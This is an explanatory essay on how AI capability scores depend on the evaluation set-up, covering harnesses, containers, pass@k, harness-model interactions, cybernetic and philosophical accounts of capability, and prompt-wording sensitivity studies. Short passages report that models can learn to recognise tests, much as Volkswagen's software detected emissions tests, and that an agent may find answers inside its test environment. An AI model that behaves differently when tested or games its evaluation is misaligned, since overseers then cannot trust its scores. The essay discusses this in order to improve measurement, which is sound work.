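# How AI capability scores depend on the test environment and the evaluator's framing

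## What goes into a capability score

A capability evaluation is meant to show what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each one. An evaluator runs a model on the tasks, marks the results and publishes a percentage, which readers usually take as a fact about the model.

A score also depends on how people word the tasks, write the software that connects the model to a computer, limit time and memory, and define success. Everything in an evaluation other than the model is the *set-up*, and it can have a large effect on the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the organisation's benchmark of unfamiliar games, in tests with different software around the model.

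### One coding task from start to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an invented task that shows most of the parts of a set-up. An AI agent has to fix a flaw that lets people log in to a program with an empty password. An agent is a model that works in a loop, reading files and running commands, rather than only replying as a chatbot would.

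The evaluator starts with the task text and must decide how much to specify. In Anthropic's example, the tests cover both an empty password field and a password that is missing altogether. If the text mentions only the empty field, an agent can follow it exactly and still fail. Anthropic mentions a similar defect in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task asks for a script without saying where to put it, but the tests check one particular location.

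The text reaches the model through the *harness*, the software that feeds a model its context, gives it tools, carries out its actions and ends the run. Many papers call it a scaffold. The harness puts a system prompt (standing instructions, such as to run the tests before finishing) before the task text and adds descriptions of the available tools. The evaluator either chooses this added text or accepts the choices of whoever wrote the harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list how the harness builds the context, handles tool calls, retries, summarizes and stops among its contributions to every score. A model and a particular harness, tested together, form a model–harness system.

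Some settings control how the model runs. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is, and reasoning effort controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers. The hosting company can also matter. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

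The *test environment* is the computer, files, network access, simulated users or game in which the model acts during the test. Here it is a container, a sealed-off compartment of a computer with its own files and share of memory. Harbor is a framework for running agent tests, and the sample configuration in its *Task Structure* documentation has one processor, 2,048 megabytes of memory, 10,240 megabytes of storage, internet access and 120 seconds for the agent. Another evaluator could change any of these settings. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) explains that memory alone involves two decisions, how much the container is guaranteed and the hard limit at which the system kills it. If an evaluator sets both to the same figure, a momentary spike in memory use can end a run for reasons that have little to do with the login flaw.

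The model and the harness then work in a loop. The model asks to read the files that handle logins, and the harness reads them in the container and returns the contents, perhaps shortened. The model produces an edit, the harness applies it, the model requests a test run, a test fails, and the loop continues. The evaluator's earlier decisions affect each turn. When the record of the work grows too long for the model to take in, the harness has to drop or summarise part of it. When the model writes a tool request in the wrong format, one harness returns a helpful error message while another ends the run.

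The run stops when the model signals that it has finished, or when it hits a limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The evaluator sets those limits and decides whether to fail a half-finished repair without testing it or to run the tests on it as it stands.

In Harbor's format, a test script runs in the container and writes a 1 to a file if the tests pass and a 0 if they fail. The script examines the state of the program, so the agent gets no credit for just saying that it fixed the flaw. The evaluator still has to decide what the tests cover. They might check only that the program now rejects an empty password, or also that everything that worked before still works. In Anthropic's example, a second model also reviews the code quality, and another check confirms that the agent opened the right files, edited something and ran the tests, though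 the guide includes all of these checks for illustration and recommends fewer in practice. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a checker is valid when it tests exactly what the task text declares. By that standard, checking that the agent opened certain files would be valid only if the task text included that requirement.

Each task is scored 1 or 0, and the published score is the average over many tasks. That average doesn't show how many attempts, or *trials*, the evaluator gave the agent at each task, or how the results were combined. If an agent repairs the login flaw in 75% of attempts and gets three attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once, written pass@3, is $1-0.25^3$, or about 98%. Its chance of succeeding all three times, written pass^3, is $0.75^3$, or about 42%.

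The *evaluator framing* is less visible than any of these settings. It consists of the evaluator's assumptions about what the task is, what counts as success and what a score indicates about the model. For example, an evaluator who classifies the login repair under "security skill" is making an assumption that no configuration file records.

### Difficulty, chance and the set-up

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks like this one and a model scores 50%. The figure alone leaves open whether the model solves half the tasks every time and the other half never, or whether it solves each task in half of its attempts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute, separates the two: variation between questions, which reflects how hard each one is for the model, and inconsistency on the same question. A little notation keeps them apart from the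 effect of the set-up. Write $p_i(m,s)$ for the chance that model $m$ solves task $i$ under set-up $s$. With $n$ tasks, the expected score is

$$S(m,s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(m,s).$$

Difficulty is how much $p_i$ varies from task to task when the model and set-up stay the same. A low score may mean only that the tasks are hard, but a faulty set-up can also produce one. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is most likely broken, so an evaluator who records it as "very hard" is probably mistaking a fault in the set-up for difficulty.

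*Run-to-run variation* is the scatter of actual scores around $S(m,s)$ when an evaluator repeats the test with nothing changed. If the model always solves the same 50 of the 100 tasks, its score does not vary. If it has an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that coding agents' scores still vary at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely next word. One cause, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is that hosting companies process requests in batches, which affects the output.

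*Set-up sensitivity* is a systematic change in scores, rankings or conclusions when $s$ changes and $m$ does not. A 6-point gap between single runs of the model with two harnesses does not by itself show set-up sensitivity. In the unfavourable case just described, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points even when the harnesses are equally good. More runs reduce this random error, but a thousand runs with one harness only give a very precise estimate of $S(m,s)$ for that harness and no information about the score with another.

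The choice of tasks is a separate source of uncertainty. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly across that wider population.

### Scores, rankings and conclusions

In the table of invented results below, two models each attempt the same tasks with two harnesses, enough times to make run-to-run variation negligible. Unlike Harness 1, Harness 2 prompts the model to check its work and try again after a failed test.

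| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
| Model B | 44% | 62% | +18 points |
| Average | 47% | 59% | +12 points |

The bottom row shows a *main effect* of the harness. Averaged over the models, Harness 2 adds 12 points. The main effect of the model is zero, because each model averages 53% over the two harnesses. But Model A leads by 6 points with Harness 1 and trails by 6 with Harness 2. The averages don't show this *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Harness 2 helps Model B three times as much as Model A, perhaps because Model B makes more mistakes that a second look catches.

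Without the interaction, both models would gain 12 points, raising Model A to 62% and Model B to 56%, and their ranking would not change. Someone who only wants to know which model is ahead could then use either harness.

Equal gains still matter to someone who acts on the level of the score. For example, a developer might have promised extra precautions for any model that reaches 60%. If both models gain equally, Model A stays below that threshold with Harness 1 and crosses it with Harness 2, so the conclusion changes although the ranking does not. The ranking can also change without affecting the decision. If the threshold were 70%, no score in the table would reach it, and the developer would make the same decision with either harness even when the models trade places.

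Two models can swap ranks only if there is an interaction, since equal gains preserve the gap between them. But some interactions leave the ranking unchanged. For example, if Model B had gained 10 points, it would have reached 54% and stayed behind.

Whether two gains count as equal also depends on the scale. A harness that halves every model's failures raises one model's score from 90% to 95% and another's from 50% to 75%. This is a strong interaction between harness and model in percentage points (5 against 25), but there is no interaction if gains are measured as the proportional reduction in failures. Model rankings within one harness are the same on both scales, which is one reason to report them alongside the size of an interaction.

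### What a score is supposed to support

Which cell of the table to publish depends on the claim being made. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to settle their purpose first because it shapes every later choice. The Network wrote its guidance for simpler tests than the login repair and formally excludes agents, but it says many of the practices also apply to them, and settling the purpose first clearly does.

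To find out the best a model can do, an evaluator looks for the prompts, tools and resources that give the highest performance, which is called *elicitation*. Model B's best score in the table is 62%, but a third harness might produce a higher one. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, whereas a failure shows only that it did not do it with that set-up.

A company about to sell a coding assistant instead needs to know how the whole product, including its harness, will perform under its time limit and with users who write vague instructions. The proper test copies those conditions, even if a cleverer set-up would produce a higher score. If customers expect the assistant to work every time, pass^3 may also be a better summary than pass@3.

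The claim that one model is better than another is the hardest of these to make precise. The Network advises evaluators always to score both models the same way, but says that whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the evaluation's purpose, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. An evaluator can therefore hold the harness fixed or give each model its best one. In the table, Model A scores higher with Harness 1 and Model B scores higher with Harness 2. When each model uses its best harness, Model B scores 62% and Model A scores 56%. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed harness as a fair basis for ranking if the ranking is applied only to that harness, and they propose a grid of two models and two harnesses as the smallest design that can reveal an interaction. They also observe that readers interpret the same published number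 as a property of the model, of the field's progress on a benchmark, or of the agent, and they consider only the last interpretation well defined. That seems right for a single cell of the table, since 44% describes only Model B with Harness 1 and any broader claim needs more cells.

A flaw in a test can undermine some claims about what a score means without affecting others. Suppose a token limit cuts Model B off just before it finishes a repair. If the score is meant to describe the model, the test has failed to measure its target, which is a problem of internal validity. If the score is meant to describe the model with this harness and this budget, it is accurate but may not hold for users with larger budgets. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) classes this second problem as one of external validity, which is whether results carry over from the test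 to real use.

These distinctions matter because people act on the scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy, and that organisations adopting AI use them to assess whether it can take over particular tasks. For safety decisions, the more serious error is a score that is too low. A developer that tests Model B with Harness 1 alone sees 44%, well below its threshold of 60%, and releases the model without the extra precautions. A user who later writes something like Harness 2 then has a system that scores 62%. For an organisation that wants to automate its repairs, the more serious error is a score that is too high, for instance because the agent found the answers in the test environment.

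Because of this interaction, a buyer who chooses Model A based on a public ranking made with Harness 1 ends up with the weaker of the two systems if their own software works like Harness 2.

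## The argument that the evaluator is part of what is measured

Some theorists doubt that anyone can say where a model ends and its test set-up begins. They argue that an evaluator helps produce the behaviour being scored, so the score is partly about the evaluator. The best-developed version of this idea predates modern AI and comes from *second-order cybernetics*, the study of systems in which the observer counts as part of the system.

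### Observers and black boxes

Cybernetics developed in the 1940s around the idea of feedback. In a heating system, for example, a thermostat turns on the boiler, the boiler warms the room, and the room's temperature affects the thermostat. In 1967 the anthropologist Margaret Mead urged the newly founded American Society for Cybernetics to organise itself in light of the ideas it studied. Heinz von Foerster, who edited the published version of her address, titled it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics".

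Von Foerster's *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1979), a later talk, contrasts a first-order cybernetics of observed systems with a second-order cybernetics of observing systems. First-order work would describe the thermostat and the room, while second-order work would also describe the engineer, who decided that the open window was outside the system and that the purpose was to hold 20 degrees. Von Foerster cites a similar distinction by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask between stating a system's purpose and stating one's own. An evaluator states the system's purpose by saying that an agent's job is to repair a login flaw, and states their own by saying that the test will inform a decision about release.

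The talk starts from the biologist Humberto Maturana's proposition that "anything said is said by an observer." Von Foerster illustrates it with obscenity. If a man calls a painting obscene, his listeners learn a lot about him and very little about the painting. Von Foerster rejects the ideal of objectivity that keeps the observer's properties out of the description, because nobody could describe anything without the properties that make description possible. But obscenity is an unusually convenient example for him, because judgments of it depend so much on taste. People with very different tastes would agree on whether a repaired program still accepts an empty password.

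*Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, by Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, gives a more technical argument based on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea of a black box, a system that observers can reach only from outside. Observers know only a finite list of the inputs they tried and the outputs they saw. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no such list is enough to determine all of a box's internal states and the rules that connect them. Two evaluators can keep accurate records of the same coding agent and still describe it very differently if one gives it only short tasks and the other gives it only tasks that overflow its memory.

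Fields and colleagues also treat the observer as a box, and Ranulph Glanville, another cyberneticist, described a similar picture in 1982. Each box supplies the other's inputs. Redrawing the boundary between the boxes changes what counts as an input but not what the pair does. The same is true of a model and its harness. Software that shortens a long file before the model reads it can count as part of the system under test or as part of the test, and the run is identical either way.

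Moore's result shows that a description from outside is incomplete, but an incomplete description can still be accurate. The result also applies only to people who are limited to inputs and outputs. A developer can inspect a model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and intervene on its internal states.

### What stays the same under repeated observation

If descriptions depend on what observers do, we need to explain why observers agree about so many things. Von Foerster explained this in 1976 with the *eigenform*, which Fields and colleagues define as an observation that stays the same, in the long run, under some class of actions. A thing counts as an object for an observer because the observer repeatedly acts on it and gets the same result.

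Arithmetic gives a simple model. Take any number, halve it, add one, and repeat. Starting from 10, the results are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2. Starting from 0, they are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, again towards 2. In symbols, if $O$ is the operation, the eigenform is the value $x^*$ for which

$$O(x^*)=x^*.$$

The value 2 depends on the operation, since repeatedly halving and adding three leads to 6 instead. The starting number and the person doing the arithmetic make no difference.

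An average score over many runs with one harness stays stable when the runs are repeated, but changing the harness is a different kind of action and may change the average.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that the evaluator is part of what is measured may mean only that set-up choices change scores. They may instead mean that a capability is a relation between a model and its test conditions, or that no statement about the model alone is possible.

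Whether set-up choices change scores is an empirical question. For a particular model and benchmark, two results from different set-ups that differ by more than chance are enough to show that they do, and the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to attribute to chance. The black-box argument can't show this, because a model could be a black box and still solve exactly the same tasks in every set-up.

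Scores can depend on the test setup without capability being a relation between the agent and the evaluator. A thermometer reads higher in direct sun than in the shade because the sun heats the instrument, and nobody concludes that air temperature is a relation between air and thermometers. Similarly, a faulty test script that rejects correct repairs lowers an agent's score without changing what the agent can do.

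The better argument for the relational view is that many capability statements are incomplete without their conditions. "It can repair the login flaw" leaves open how long the agent has and whether it can run the tests. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, puts the conditions into the definition. Some tasks have prerequisites, as when a model has to read the figures off a chart before it can add them up. For a task $X$ whose prerequisites are in state $a$, the capability is

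$$\mathrm{Cap}(X;a)=P(X=1\mid do(A=a)),$$

where $X=1$ means success and "do" means that the evaluator sets the state of the prerequisites instead of waiting to see what it is. If the evaluator supplies nothing, the result is the model's "natural" capability. Supplying correct prerequisites gives its "intrinsic" capability, and supplying false ones gives its "resilience" capability. A model might add perfectly when someone hands it the right figures and fail when it has to read them itself. Neither result is an error in measuring the other, so for cases like this the relational view is right.

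The relational view still allows statements about the model alone. In the last section, $p_i(m,s)$ was the chance that model $m$ solves task $i$ under set-up $s$. The complete list of these values, one for every $s$, describes the model itself rather than the model in one set-up. Similarly, the amount of sugar that dissolves in a litre of water depends on the temperature, but the curve relating the two is a fact about sugar and water that holds whatever the current temperature. An evaluator will never see the complete list, but can have good evidence about large parts of it.

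Maturana is right that people still have to choose the words "task" and "success", and a defender of the strongest claim might cite this. But people also have to choose the words they use to describe sugar, so this gives no special reason to distrust statements about AI models.

### Stability across set-ups as a test

Eigenforms suggest a practical way to decide which statements about a model to accept. The evaluator lists the set-up changes that should not matter if the statement is true, makes those changes, and keeps the statement only if it survives. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the listed set-ups and $\delta$ the largest difference that the evaluator is willing to ignore. Using $S(m,s)$ for the expected score, as before, a score is stable over $\mathcal{S}$ if

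$$\max_{s,s'\in\mathcal{S}}|S(m,s)-S(m,s')|\le\delta.$$

A ranking of two models is stable if the same model leads under every $s$ in $\mathcal{S}$.

In the last section's invented table, Model B's score changes by 18 points between the harnesses and the ranking reverses, so a claim about that score or the ranking fails the test. The weaker claim that both models solve at least 40% of the tasks passes, as does the claim that both do better with Harness 2. With many models and harnesses, evaluators can address the same question statistically by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

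*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) starts from the practical problem of choosing training data and reaches a similar definition. It treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share structured conditions. A single failure counts only as an observation, because the cause may be an unlucky output, an ambiguous question or a marking program that parsed the answer incorrectly.

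The test's most obvious limit is that its result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ includes a harness that can't open files, no coding ability will pass the test, whereas if it includes only small changes of wording, many might. A buyer who will only ever use one harness has no reason to demand stability across ten, so the claim being tested has to determine what $\mathcal{S}$ includes.

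A stable result can also be wrong, since a model that memorised a benchmark's answers during training may score equally well with every harness. If a model writes a working cyberattack with only one elaborate harness out of fifty, its attack score is unstable, but a safety team still needs to know about that harness. The team should repeat the test with that harness to check that the success recurs, and should not discount it because the other 49 failed.

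### Accounts that keep capability in the model

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail when the room is badly lit or he is distracted, but he still has the ability. They think the same holds for language models. A better prompt can raise a score considerably, and it is natural to say that the prompt drew out an ability the model already had.

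A simple way to separate ability from performance is to say that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe most machine-learning researchers use this definition, but they find it too permissive. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for 23 plus 34, the model will give the right answer every time without adding the numbers.

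Their alternative is a conditional analysis, in which a model can do a task if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model "tries" if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which doesn't require the model to have intentions. To test for this, an evaluator changes the input in two ways. If the original question is "what is 23 plus 34", changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model that answers "57" to everything fails the first test.

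The evaluator then tries several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and counts successes among the rest. For example, if a model solves 40 tasks out of 100, fails at 30 and refuses the other 30, its ordinary score is 40%, but its success rate when it tries is 40 out of 70, or 57%. An evaluator who could label failures as non-attempts after seeing them could push this rate as high as they liked, which is a good reason for Harding and Sharadin's rule that the evaluator must decide in advance what counts as trying. They also warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries on only a narrow range of tasks.

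The analysis handles some awkward cases well. If a company puts a perfect filter between a model and its users, so that no harmful text ever gets through, the model can still produce such text even though the deployed system can't. Philosophers say the filter has "masked" the ability. A harder case would be a model trained so well on human preferences that it would never attempt hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say that it had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and point to an amendment from the literature on human abilities, which requires that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model. Their test for trying also doesn't suit every task, such as translation, where almost any change to the source text is relevant.

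Harding and Sharadin define "the model" as the core mathematical function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the procedure for picking a token from those scores. They call this choice largely conventional and suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. This is close to the movable boundary in Fields and colleagues' picture. For example, a model given a calculator will change its answers when the numbers change, but not when only the wording does. It therefore passes the test for trying, and it succeeds at the task. Whether the model itself can multiply, or only the model with its calculator, depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the model.

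Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, keep capability in the model by a statistical route. They start from classical test theory, which treats a person's test score as a true score plus random error that averages zero. They argue that this fails for AI systems because wording, settings and context shift scores systematically. They therefore write the score $\phi_i$ on question $i$ as

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+r(h)+g(c)+\dots+\epsilon_i.$$

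Here $\theta_i$ is the underlying capability on that question, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. The other terms are shifts due to the wording $x_i$, settings such as temperature $h$, and context such as the system prompt $c$. (Their function $s$ is unrelated to the set-up $s$ used above.)

Scores alone can't separate a model's capability from the effect of the set-up, although writing them as separate terms makes capability look like a property of the model alone. If you add 10 points to $\theta_i$ and subtract 10 from $s(x_i)$, every predicted score stays the same. Jo and Wilson recognize this problem and assume that the shifts average zero over the natural ways of wording a question, so capability means average performance over those wordings. Nobody knows exactly what that range of wordings is, and benchmark authors usually write only one version of each question.

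Jo and Wilson argue more generally that every score already rests on some theory of capability. A plain percentage treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each question its own difficulty and power to separate strong from weak test-takers, so two models with the same percentage can receive different ability estimates. Another family of methods models the gap between competence and performance with a "slip" probability of failing a question despite having the skills and a "guess" probability of passing without them. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to say which theory they are using, but do not call any of them the correct one.

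In the invented table, that choice determines whether one model scores higher than the other. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models by finding the conditions in which each does best, and by that standard Model B wins. Averaging over conditions, as Jo and Wilson do for wordings, produces a tie if the two harnesses count equally. So under the accounts that place capability in the model, the evaluator still has to choose how to summarise results over many conditions.

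### The idea applied to AI

Johnson (2026) comes closest to saying that evaluation creates what it measures. Her University of Sydney doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, describes prompting and evaluation as interventions that help constitute what evaluators observe. She borrows an analogy from quantum physics to argue that a model contains no fixed answer before someone asks a question. Her evidence is mainly about values. When she asked Google's LaMDA about family in nearly equivalent ways, using "important", "not important" or "unimportant" in the question, the outputs diverged.

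Only part of this argument applies to capability. If a model's answers about the importance of family change with the wording, there may be no further fact about what it "really" values, because the question has no answer key. But anyone can check the result of a sum or a login repair. The quantum analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a model with fixed weights and settings has definite probabilities for its next token under every prompt, whether or not anyone samples from them. Johnson's point about agents, made in work linked to the thesis, does apply to capability. Early steps in an agent's run affect later ones, so a final output is little evidence of how easily the run could have gone differently. Her own benchmark also depends on stability in practice. Single prompts gave unstable results, so she switched to sets of paraphrases, which were more reliable.

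A second argument starts from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem in cybernetics, which states roughly that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. An evaluation can look like a regulator because it should produce "pass" when the AI system and its test world together have some property and "fail" otherwise. On this view, the evaluation has to contain a fuller model of the world as tasks become more complex. Coding tests already include partial copies of a developer's working environment. A test for honesty might need a model of the AI system itself, with assumptions about how it stores beliefs and acts on them. If those assumptions are wrong, the score will be wrong too.

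The argument is a useful warning about hidden assumptions, but the theorem adds little to it. A regulator acts on a system to control an outcome, whereas an evaluator classifies the outcome. A script that checks whether a program rejects an empty password needs a correct account of the program, but no theory of the agent that repaired it. The argument has more force for traits such as honesty, where the evaluator has to infer something hidden. But every science that studies hidden properties has this difficulty, and psychologists deal with it by varying the situation, using several measures and checking that people understood the task. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) turns the warning into a form for tests of social abilities, which records how the evaluator defines the ability, which parts of it the test exercises and which conclusions the results can support.

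Evaluation can also change AI systems over months and years, because developers build towards the tests. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) thinks this is worse than Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Goodhart's law assumes that the quality being measured stays fixed while the measure drifts away from it, but Kalaitzidis argues that the field's idea of that quality changes too. Once a benchmark for "reasoning" guides research, the systems that do well on it become the field's idea of what reasoning is, and nobody inside the field can see what that idea has lost.

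Kalaitzidis supports this with an audit of a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously. They suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a human need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis objects that earlier training could let a system match humans on this count without learning from feedback while attempting the task. He proposes cutting off the feedback to see whether the improvement stops. He also asks for tests in which the task, surroundings and social context change in ways the system could not predict from its training, and treats stable performance across them as necessary evidence.

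The remedy is a good experiment, but the audit examines one proposal and tests no system, so it can't show that the field's concepts have shifted in this way. It also doesn't support the view that capability doesn't exist apart from the evaluator. Kalaitzidis criticises benchmarks for failing to detect whether a mechanism is present in the system, which only makes sense if the mechanism's presence doesn't depend on the benchmark. He says his framework should be abandoned if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well as tests designed by his method.

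In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco make the institutional version of the argument, that evaluations are not external to AI systems because the same competition and incentives shape both. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. They add that AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. They overstate this when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way, since the weights do not change in an ordinary benchmark run. The adaptation happens when a developer trains the next version.

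Their proposals don't depend on that detail. They want oversight bodies to check regularly whether a metric still measures what it was meant to measure, to use several metrics that constrain one another, and to set an expiry date for each major evaluation framework. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. These checks would make little sense if there were nothing for a metric to measure.

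### The charge of relativism

A common worry about observer-based theories is that they make every description as good as any other. If this were true of AI evaluations, a developer whose model crossed a danger threshold could attribute the score to the evaluator's framing, and a rival could do the same with any impressive result.

Von Foerster did not accept this conclusion. In the 1979 talk he rejects "subjectivity" along with "objectivity", on the ground that the negation of a nonsensical statement is also nonsense. That argument won't persuade anyone who thinks objectivity makes sense. His *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991) gives a better one, that only some questions are open. Others have answers that follow from the framework in which people ask them. For example, 3,396,714 is divisible by 2 for everybody who uses ordinary arithmetic. Open questions have no such answer, so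 people have to choose one and take responsibility for the choice.

Once an evaluator has stated the model version, tasks, harness, limits and scoring rule, the model's success rate is a matter of fact, and another laboratory can repeat the test to check the published figure. But the evaluator chooses the set-up and, by von Foerster's standard, can't escape responsibility for that choice by calling the resulting number objective.

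Evidence can also count against a choice of set-up, which takes the reply further than von Foerster did. In Harding and Sharadin's example, testing Kevin on Yuan dynasty vases is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough, which can be investigated. Likewise, a company can compare a public ranking with its own records of which model fixed more of its bugs. If the two disagree, the benchmark's framing suited that company poorly, even if the test was run carefully.

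Agreement between observers also helps. According to Fields and colleagues, von Foerster's theory avoids solipsism, the view that only one's own mind is certain to exist, because each observer's world contains other observers. When evaluators with different harnesses and interests get the same result, that result is less likely to come from one evaluator's habits. They may still share a mistake, such as using the same faulty test script.

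These arguments don't establish how much scores shift. Moore's theorem holds whether a box's scores move by half a point or by 40 points from one harness to another. Jo and Wilson's equation has a term for each kind of shift, but its size has to be estimated from data. Harding and Sharadin tell evaluators to try several sets of conditions, but their analysis can't be used to predict how much higher the best score will be than the first. To measure the size of a shift, an evaluator has to keep the model fixed, change one part of the set-up and count the successes.

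## Experiments that change what the model is told

The text a model reads is the easiest part of a test set-up to change. An evaluator can rewrite the instructions and rerun the test with the same model, questions and marking rule. If the score changes by more than run-to-run variation can explain, the new text caused the difference.

### How a wording study works

Researchers start with the template of a multiple-choice test, the fixed text around each question, and write many versions that a competent reader would take to mean the same thing. A format study changes only punctuation, spacing, capitals or the numbering of the options, so "Answer: B" might become "ANSWER - (2)". A paraphrase study changes the words, for example from "choose the correct option" to "which of these is right?" Every model answers the same questions with every version of the template, so differences in difficulty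 between questions can't explain a change in score.

Researchers usually report whether the models keep the same ranking and how far each model's score moves. The *spread* is the gap between a model's best and worst scores across the wordings. To pass the last section's stability test, the spread has to stay within $\delta$.

Adding wordings can widen the spread between the best and worst scores but never narrow it, so a spread over 10 wordings is not comparable with one over 300. Chance also inflates the spread, because the best score tends to be a lucky one and the worst an unlucky one. The standard deviation across wordings has less of this problem.

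### Early results

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats by varying separators, spaces, capitals and item numbering. They used it to test Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The prompts included a few worked examples, which the researchers kept the same throughout.

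With only 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. For the Llama 2 models, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points, and the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version varied by up to 76 points. GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The format also changed how the models ranked. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, the other model won by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant. A format that helped one model often helped another very little, so giving every model the same format does not make a comparison neutral.

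A few months later, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied paraphrases on a much larger scale, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 generated new versions of the instructions and people removed the faulty ones, leaving roughly 175 to 240 versions per task. The researchers measured agreement between the model rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every wording puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. $W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder ones.

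Changing a single word sometimes affected scores. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Cases like these deserve less weight than the $W$ values. A task with 240 wordings has 28,680 pairs in which to find a dramatic reversal, and each score is based on only 100 questions, so a few changed answers can reorder models with similar scores.

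### The answer-matching objection

Both studies used strict marking. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability. Mizrahi and colleagues marked many tasks by exact string matching, which accepts only the expected characters.

Strict marking can be enough to make a model's score change with the wording of the prompt. Suppose the correct option is B, carbon dioxide, and the marking program accepts only the letter. If the model writes "B" with one wording and "The answer is carbon dioxide" with another, the program marks the second answer wrong even though both are right.

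Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and, where possible, scored the results both with each benchmark's conventional method and with a second language model as a judge. For multiple choice, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and doesn't use a written answer. The judge read the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response meant the same thing as the correct answer.

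On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The models' rankings also varied less between templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under both templates.

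| Benchmark | Conventional marking | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, and rankings were as stable with it as with the judge (0.96 for both). Replacing the judge with a model from another company made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge. The team also had people mark 600 answers per benchmark (50 questions with 12 templates each), and their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's.

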